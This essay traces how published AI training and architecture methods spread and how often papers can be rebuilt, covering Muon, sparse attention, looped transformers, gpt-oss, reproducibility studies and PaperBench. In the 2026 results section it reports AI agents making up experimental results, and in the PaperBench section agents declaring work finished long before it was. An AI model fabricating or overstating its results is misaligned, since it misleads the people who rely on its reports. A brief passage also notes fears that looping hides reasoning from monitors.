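Moonshot ran its own experiments before making these changes. In small models, choosing 8 experts from 384 reached the same loss with about 13% less compute than choosing 8 from 256. Doubling the number of attention calculations lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but increased the compute needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. Moonshot wanted K2 to work through long tasks with software tools, so it chose the smaller number. DeepSeek's report gave Moonshot a good starting point, but it still needed staff and chips to find out which parts suited its own product.

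None of Muon's named contributors is an author of Moonshot's scaling paper, so Moonshot's work is good evidence that an experienced company can use a public description of a method to train a very large model. Newcomers now have an easier start because PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use, includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Larger batches improved Muon's results further but did not help AdamW. In one of the models, though, some of the weights trained better with AdamW.

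### DeepSeek's sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. DeepSeek published a way to reduce this in September 2025, in its report on an experimental model called DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A small extra network, the indexer, estimates how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ).

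The network computes the queries q and the multipliers w from the current token, and the key k from the earlier one. The model then applies its main attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 60. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but its calculations are small and use low-precision arithmetic, so they take much less computing time than the main attention would.

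DeepSeek added the indexer to a model it had already trained. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on about 2 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported that the new model scored about as well as its predecessor. It cut its API prices by more than half and released the weights and the code to run the model.

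Z.ai, which had paid for GLM-130B's computing when it was called Zhipu.AI, used the design in GLM-5 in February 2026, less than five months later. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights and uses 40 billion for each token. In its technical report, Z.ai calls the design DeepSeek Sparse Attention and cites DeepSeek's work. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai converted a model it had trained with full attention, but it found that about 20 billion tokens of sparse training were enough, around 2% of what DeepSeek had used.

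Z.ai had more trouble during reinforcement learning. The fast code for picking the highest-scoring tokens did not always pick the same ones from the same input, and the model got worse within a few steps. Z.ai switched to slower code that always gives the same result, and kept the indexer's weights fixed during this stage. A reader would not learn about such a problem from a formula alone. But Z.ai had DeepSeek's code as well as its report, so GLM-5 is weaker evidence than Muon that a written description is enough.

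### Running the same layers again

A transformer normally passes each token's vector through a stack of layers once, and every layer has its own weights. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google and the University of Amsterdam applied a single layer repeatedly. Their model could also learn when to stop for each token, so it could do more computation on harder ones. Researchers call such models looped or recurrent-depth transformers.

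The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a recent example, the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B from July 2026. It runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, so its layer weights need roughly half the memory of those in a similar model with 44 separate layers. It does about as much computation as that model would, and it also has to store keys and values for both passes.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger version in which the user can choose the number of passes. It has three parts:

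e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ).

P has two layers that turn the text x into vectors e. The core, R, has four layers and runs r times, each time updating a state s that starts as random numbers. C has two layers that turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token. The core receives e on every pass because otherwise the result could depend on the random starting point instead of the text. With 32 passes, the model performs 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layer computations with only eight layers.

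Training used a random number of passes, averaging 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, the training program computed updates to the core's weights from only the last eight passes. The model has 3.5 billion weights, about 1.5 billion of them in the core, so running the core 32 times takes about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

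Geiping and colleagues trained it on 795 billion tokens using 4,096 AMD chips on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. At the speeds they report, that took roughly eight days and 1.7 × 10²³ operations. This is a little over half of GPT-3's training compute, for a model with a fiftieth of the weights. They had enough computer time for only one full-size run. Several ways of normalising the vectors had worked almost equally well in small models, but the large one needed a particular arrangement.

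The table shows percentages of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model, fewest passes | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| Looped model, most passes | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | 34.6 | 63.3 | 25.7 |
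| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 40.3 | 75.5 | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 57.4 | 80.5 | 60.6 |

More passes clearly helped, and at its best the looped model beat Pythia, which has twice as many weights. It scored far below OLMo 2, but OLMo 2 was trained on five times as much text. The team had also trained their model on a lot of code and mathematics, skills that these tests hardly measure. According to Raschka, HellaSwag scores level off after about eight passes, while scores on mathematics and programming tests keep improving with more. Geiping and colleagues released their data, code and weights, so a company could study the design closely. They called their model a proof of concept, and a company would still have to find out whether looping was worth the extra computation in a much larger one.

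### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra repeats layers. Raschka points out that OpenAI could also have reached that depth by adding ordinary layers.

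Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article about safety experts' concerns over Astra's design, treats the looping as a fact and writes that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use. That statement would confirm the looping, but Kahn does not quote it. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, considered looping highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture.

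If his figure is right, Astra must loop far less than Geiping's model, which runs four of its eight layers about 32 times. A network with as many distinct layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice, or a few of them more often. Outsiders cannot work out more than that because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

The gain from looping is also uncertain. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but names none of them. Raschka cites a September 2026 paper that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, total weights and memory use. The paper estimated that looping cuts training compute by 6.8% to 18%. Critics fear that companies will move more of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into repeated layers, where people cannot monitor it. Raschka sees no strong evidence that looping has made Astra's written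 reasoning less reliable.

Astra is therefore weak evidence that a published design spread to OpenAI. Even if the report is accurate, OpenAI may have developed its version independently of Geiping's work, since the basic idea had been public for eight years.

### The architecture of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show more clearly what the company was using. OpenAI released the weights of two of them on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, so anyone could inspect the architecture directly. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion for each token. Nearly all its main parts match designs that researchers had already published.

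| Part of gpt-oss | What it does | Earlier public description |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to 4 of 128 small networks | Google, 2017 |
| Alternating attention | Lets every second layer look back only 128 tokens | OpenAI, 2019 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps vectors at a steady size | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Controls what passes through each expert | Google, 2020 |
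| Rotary position embeddings | Mark word order by rotating queries and keys | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by sharing keys and values | Google, 2023 |
| YaRN | Extends the model to longer texts | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, 2023 |
| Learned attention sink | Lets a token give little attention to any other token | MIT and Meta, 2023 |

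OpenAI's model card cites papers for most of these. Jianlin Su, who led the work on rotary embeddings, later co-wrote Moonshot's Muon paper, so both companies used published research by some of the same people. OpenAI added some details of its own, such as limiting extreme values inside the experts, but a competitor who had read the literature would have found no large architectural secret in gpt-oss.

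The weights are much less informative about how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI said it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, and then used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3. It did not publish the data, the exact token count, the training code or the reinforcement learning procedure. Many different datasets and procedures could produce good weights for the same architecture, and nobody can work backwards from the weights to find out which ones OpenAI used.

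Even the published compute figure leaves the number of training tokens uncertain. OpenAI said the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that is 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 10% of this speed, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives about 24 trillion tokens, and at 40% it gives about 98 trillion. OpenAI did not disclose the run's efficiency or how much of the time went to reinforcement learning.

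Because OpenAI was giving gpt-oss away, it may have left out designs that it wanted to keep for GPT-5, which it released two days later. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI could build a strong model from public architectural parts, but not whether its best models also used unpublished ones.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In late 2024, Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about a year. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months on average, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 was about four. The 2024 estimate used a different method, so the difference between it and the later ones is not an exact measure of how much the gap shrank.

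The newer estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. No single test would work for the whole period, because early models fail the hard tests and later ones get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. As in InstructGPT's reward model, σ turns a number into a value between 0 and 1. To use invented figures, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and α is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the available results, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. It can then find when the best closed models reached a given capability and how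 long open-weight models took to reach it.

This lag in matching a model's results does not measure how long its method stays secret. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 on many tests 16 months after GPT-4's release, but nobody learned from this how OpenAI had built GPT-4, because Meta could reach similar scores with its own design, data and chips. A method can also be public long before anyone matches the result. OpenAI published most of GPT-3's method in 2020, and two years later no freely downloadable model was clearly better.

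The lag can also be much shorter than the time a method stays secret, because a developer may have had the method for months before releasing the model. Some developers may also catch up by distilling closed models instead of finding the method. An average across many benchmarks can hide large differences. R1, for example, matched o1 in mathematics but was much worse at recalling facts. The lag is more useful for estimating how long a company can charge for a capability that nobody offers for free. If that period is three or four months, keeping the method secret for longer may bring in little extra money.

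### Which published ideas saved the most compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to work out which methods had made training more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold saving. Drawing on other papers, the team estimated that further innovations accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

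They found most of the missing progress when they trained models of different sizes. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM, the main recurrent network it replaced, grows with compute. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls with compute C as C^−a for a transformer and C^−b for an LSTM, with a larger than b, then the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as C^(a/b). The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^(a/b − 1). If a/b were 1.25, using 10,000 times more compute would make that ratio ten times larger.

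The saving from DeepMind's Chinchilla rule also grows with scale, because the mistake it corrected wastes a larger share of computation as budgets rise. Most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion at every size. When they extended their results to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the move to transformers. They estimated that transformers and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for 91% of the gains at the largest scale in 2025.

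Both of those innovations came from public papers, so the researchers' findings suggest that the most valuable advances of the period were open to everyone. But the researchers could test only methods they knew about, and the period they studied ended in 2023, just as leading companies began to publish less. They also extrapolated their largest figures from small models to sizes far larger than any they trained. Their study covers training efficiency and leaves out most of what reinforcement learning has added since.

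The dependence on scale also affects who can benefit from a paper. A university that tests a new architecture on small models may see almost no gain and drop it, while a company with a much bigger budget would find it very valuable. Muon's advantage, by contrast, shrank in larger models until Moonshot changed the update. In both cases, only laboratories that can afford large experiments can find out for themselves how well the published method works at scale.

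## 2018–2026: how often a paper can be rebuilt

Moonshot and Z.ai got published designs to work in their own models, but a few successes don't show how often a published method works for someone else. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2018, at first by checking and rebuilding papers by hand. More recently, they have given papers to AI agents to rebuild. These agents are language models that can write programs, run them and act on the results.

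### Three kinds of reproducibility

People who call a result reproducible can mean quite different things.

| What an outsider does | What the outsider needs from the authors | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on the authors' data | Code, data and details of the computer set-up | The reported numbers really came from that program |
| Writes a new program from the paper and tests it on the same data | A complete description and the data | The description is sufficient, and the result does not depend on one program |
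| Uses the method on new data or in a new model | A complete description | The gain holds outside the original experiment |

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) draw much the same distinctions in *State of the Art*. A company that wants a product has its own data, model and customers, so it needs the gain to hold in a new setting, as Moonshot did with Muon.

Gundersen and Kjensmo point out that this kind of reproducibility requires the least from the authors, because the outsider supplies the program and the data. That leaves most of the work to the outsider, and a failure is hard to explain because the paper may omit a detail, the new program may contain a mistake, or the method may not help in that setting.

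### What papers left out

Gundersen and Kjensmo took 100 papers from each of four AI conferences between 2013 and 2016, choosing most of them at random. Of the 400 papers, 325 reported experiments. In each of these they looked for 16 items, five about the method, four about the data and seven about the experiment. A paper's overall score is the average of its shares in the three groups. Suppose a paper states its problem and outlines its program (2 of 5), shares its training and test data (2 of 4), and describes its settings but nothing else about the experiment (1 of 7). It scores

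(0.40 + 0.50 + 0.14)/3 = 0.35.

The average score was only 0.24, and no paper included everything. Papers from 2016 scored slightly higher than those from 2013 and 2014, mostly because they documented their experiments better.

These scores probably make the problem look worse than it was for someone building a system. Four of the five method items, such as the research question, concern the purpose and framing of the work, and Gundersen and Kjensmo counted them only if the paper named them explicitly. They did not try to rebuild anything, so their average of 26% for the method items is not a success rate, although others have compared it with one.

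They cite an earlier study that did try to repeat the results of 402 papers on computer systems. Its researchers succeeded for 32.3% of the papers without contacting the authors and for 48.3% with their help.

### One researcher's 255 attempts

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reviews 255 papers whose methods Raff had tried to program himself, without using the authors' code. He began these attempts between 2012 and 2017, often to add methods to his own machine-learning library. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He generally counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. He was lenient about speed, and would accept a 300-fold speedup if a paper claimed 700-fold.

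He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones went with success. Ten did, including several of those below.

| Feature | Relationship with success |
|---|---|
| Readings he needed before he had a full program | He always succeeded when one was enough |
| Hyperparameters given | More success |
| More tables per page | More success |
| More equations per page | Less success |
| Authors had released their code | No significant relationship |
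| Year of publication | No significant relationship |
| Experiments needed a cluster of computers | He never succeeded |

With 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one feature would appear to matter by chance. Most of the ten relationships were far too strong to be explained by chance, but those for tables and equations were the weakest. The number of readings also partly depends on how the attempt went, since readers return to a paper more often when its method is hard to program.

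Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He rebuilt 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, since he rebuilt only 46% of these 50 papers, compared with 68% of the papers he did not email about. Authors who knew their method worked may also have been more willing to answer.

The replies might have conveyed tacit knowledge, as visits did for Collins's laser builders, or just facts missing from the paper. Raff's recollections suggest missing facts, because he remembered unclear notation, omitted steps, missing hyperparameters and equations whose slopes he had to work out himself. Authors could have fixed all of these in writing. Some of his failed attempts might have succeeded with more time, since he rarely suspected that a result was false and one attempt succeeded after four and a half years of occasional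 work.

His success rate is for one experienced programmer working on papers he chose. A sizable share were well-known methods that others had already rebuilt and explained in lecture notes, which probably raised the rate. But he was not an expert in every subject, and he failed to rebuild any of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness.

Raff's failures on clusters matter most for large models. He had access to clusters, so a lack of machines does not explain the failures. He suspected that papers left out details about how to organise the computers, or that the available software was not yet good enough. But teams have since rebuilt much larger systems, including models like GPT-3, so his record mainly shows how hard this work was for one person.

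### What NeurIPS changed

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced three measures to make its papers easier to reproduce (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, 2020).

The conference told authors that it expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. The policy may not explain the whole rise, because the share at ICML, another large conference, was already 67% that year. Most papers from companies eventually came with code, though often only after acceptance.

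Authors also had to fill in a checklist. About 97% said they had described their method clearly, but such answers are weak evidence because authors are poor judges of what an outsider needs to know. Reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have supplied code with their first submission. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful.

Finally, the conference invited people to reproduce the accepted papers. Participants from 73 institutions signed up for 173 papers, often as a university course project. They chose the papers themselves and could use any code the authors had released. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate, because most of the reports were too nuanced for a single score. They also had no conclusive evidence that the three measures had improved the quality of papers.

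Publishing code makes a result easier to rerun, but it may do little to improve the paper's written description. Raff found that papers with released code were no easier than others to rebuild without using that code. This may not matter much to a company, which can usually read the code too if the licence allows it.

### PaperBench

Rebuilding a paper by hand takes days or weeks of skilled work, so agents that could do it would make published methods easier to use. OpenAI researchers tested this in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). They gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asked them to write all the code and repeat the experiments. The agents could search the web but not use the authors' code. They had 12 hours and one Nvidia A10, a modest AI chip.

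The researchers worked with an author of each paper for several weeks to write a marking scheme. It divides the paper's results into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 in all. Some of these ask whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether that code ran, and others whether the results matched the paper. A language model marks each as passed or failed, and the scores are then combined from the bottom up. If a part of the paper has components with scores sᵢ and weights wᵢ, its score is

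Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A PaperBench score gives credit for writing and running code as well as for matching results, so it is not the share of results that an agent reproduced. Suppose, to simplify, that writing a paper's code has a weight of 2, running it has a weight of 1 and matching the results has a weight of 2. An agent that writes all the code, runs half the experiments and matches no results scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 50%.

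The table shows the first scores. In the second set-up, the agents could not stop early and were instructed to work in small steps.

| Model | Main set-up | Could not stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

In the main set-up, most of the models often gave up or declared the work finished long before time ran out. Changing the instructions was enough to put o1 ahead of Claude, so the scores partly depend on how well the instructions suited each model.

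For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people tried each paper, and the researchers extended only the best attempt. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Skilled readers can therefore spend 48 hours on a paper and still be far from finished, although these people worked part-time with limited hardware and might have scored higher under better conditions.

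PaperBench is easier than a real rebuild in one respect. The original authors supplied notes that clarified their papers, so the agents had some of the help that Raff had to request by email.

### Results from 2026

The PaperBench scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and later models are much more capable. The best recent evidence comes from *RECLAIM* (September 2026), which sorts papers by what their authors released. The strongest agent overall used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

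| What the authors released | Papers DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code | 12% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate for papers without code, at 15%. These rates suggest that agents in 2026 still had serious difficulty working from written descriptions. But the groups contain different papers, and authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or choose simpler experiments. Models more capable than DeepSeek-V4-Flash were available by then, so the best possible rates were probably higher.

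Agents did better in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which measured success on individual tasks from 15 papers. Its baseline agents succeeded on 80.2% of the easy tasks, 62.9% of the medium ones and 46.0% of the hard ones. When researchers supplied the same work as a structured package designed for agents, success rates rose to 85.1%, 68.5% and 54.5%. With one such package, an agent rewrote the original program for a different software library and trained 17 models, while the baseline agent made only three training attempts. A clearer package may therefore save an agent much computing and time.

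Agents also made up results in two baseline runs and in one run with a structured package. In the structured-package run, the agent reported identical accuracy for every version of an experiment, and the marker noticed. A company that relied on an agent to test a published method would need its own way to catch made-up results, or it might build a product on a gain that did not exist.

Some other studies use a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code, without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small part of that version and limited its agents to an hour. High scores on the code-only version are weak evidence that an agent has rebuilt a paper successfully. In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored 43.4% on it, well above its score on the full test, and the two scores were only weakly correlated across papers.

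### Small experiments and large training runs

PaperBench shows how far such tests are from rebuilding a large model. An A10 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, so in 12 hours it can do no more than

125 trillion × 43,200 seconds = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That allowance is less than a quarter of the compute used to train the larger transformer of 2017, and training GPT-3 took about 58,000 times the allowance. The agents used far less than they were allowed. Their finished programs took an average of five and a half minutes when the researchers ran them from a clean start.

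Each 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400, and marking it cost another $66. That is cheap compared with several days of an expert's time, provided the agent succeeds. But Cottier estimated that compute for a project like GPT-3 cost 16 times as much as salaries. If so, agents that did all the staff's work for free would have cut the combined cost by only about 6%.

Agents could save more if they prevented wasted training runs or replaced engineers who are hard to hire, but they would have to keep a run as large as OPT-175B's going, as Meta's engineers did. Neither PaperBench nor the 2026 results show an agent doing this. The evidence so far shows lower costs only for rebuilding small experiments, not for repeating large training runs.

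### A gain that failed to transfer

Even a correct rebuild may not bring the reported gain. Looped models, which developers normally train from the start to repeat some of their layers, are a recent example. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies looping to finished models without further training, which would let a company try it on any open-weight model.

Simply repeating layers usually makes a finished model worse, because the later layers receive vectors unlike those they saw in training. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the layers in smaller steps. If x is the input to a group of layers and g(x) is its normal output, the basic version applies

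x ← x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

Suppose x is a single number instead of a vector and starts at 1, and the layers halve their input. The normal output is 0.5. Repeating the layers twice in full gives 0.25. Two half-steps, each moving x halfway to the layers' output, give 0.75 and then about 0.56, which is much closer to the 0.5 that the later layers normally receive.

Chen and colleagues argue that each group of layers roughly follows a smooth path, and that smaller steps follow it more accurately. In this example the path ends at 0.61, so 0.56 is closer than 0.5. But the later layers were trained to work with 0.5, so following the path more accurately won't necessarily produce better answers. In the researchers' own demonstration with a tiny network, looping with two small steps gave a lower average error (0.36) than looping with two full steps (2.88), but the error was lowest without looping (0.015).

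The case for looping therefore depends on the tests of real models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, looping raised the score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 57.1% to 59.8%, a gain of 2.6 percentage points after rounding. Chen and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and test, and scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27, changed by 0.3 points or less in 12, and fell by more than 0.3 points in 6. The largest gain for a 30-billion-weight model was 1.1 points, on a different test.

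Gains therefore seem to shrink in larger models, but the evidence is weak. The researchers fixed the settings for the 30-billion-weight model in advance, whereas their main results for smaller models show the best configuration for each model family. This difference alone could make the smaller models' gains look larger. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, the average gain from looping four layers rose with size, from 0.22 to 0.55 to 0.85 points.

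In October 2026 Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, tried the method on two newer and larger Qwen models. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that neither improved. The table shows results for the 27-billion-weight model on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if looping had no effect.

| Layers repeated | Passes | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
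|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model run again | 1 | −0.06 | 0.69 |
| 32–35 | 2 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| 32–35 | 3 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 33–36 | 2 | −0.51 | 0.06 |
| 30–33 | 2 | −0.59 | 0.04 |

The p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points either way for the looped versions. If the measurements are sound, the test rules out a gain close to 2.6 points from these settings on this model, but not a gain of a few tenths of a point. Settings or tasks that the company did not try could still produce a larger gain.

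Digisensus also checked its program by running the extra passes, discarding their results, and confirming that the model's answers exactly matched the original's. For the other model, which has 125 billion weights, this check failed at first because of a bug in how the program handled the model's memory of the text. Without the check, the company would have blamed looping for damage caused by the bug.

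The company also nearly made the opposite mistake. Looping made the larger model more likely to answer with any of the letters, including the wrong ones. Because this made the correct letter more likely too, the model seemed to have improved, but it was no better at picking the right one.

The test is weaker evidence about whether Chen and colleagues' original result was correct. Digisensus does not report repeating the experiment on the 4-billion-weight model, and it changed several things besides the model's size. Its 27-billion-weight model uses a different kind of layer in 48 of its 64 layers. Chen and colleagues put five worked examples in each MMLU-Pro prompt, while Digisensus gave none and scored the letter that the model preferred at the start of its answer. Any of these differences might have removed the gain.

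The result from the 125-billion-weight model is even weaker evidence. Digisensus repeated whole groups of layers, but Chen and colleagues advise repeating each layer separately in mixture-of-experts models like this one, because repeating a whole group can send a token to different experts on each pass. Digisensus also used only 3,000 questions in its follow-up test of the two most promising settings, which is too few to rule out a gain of about one point.

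The test also comes from a single company, and nobody has reviewed it. To find out why the gain disappeared, someone could run the company's program on the original 4-billion-weight model with the original prompts. If the 2.6 points came back, they could change the prompts, the type of layer and the size of the model one at a time. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be a difference between the two programs or a flaw in the original result.
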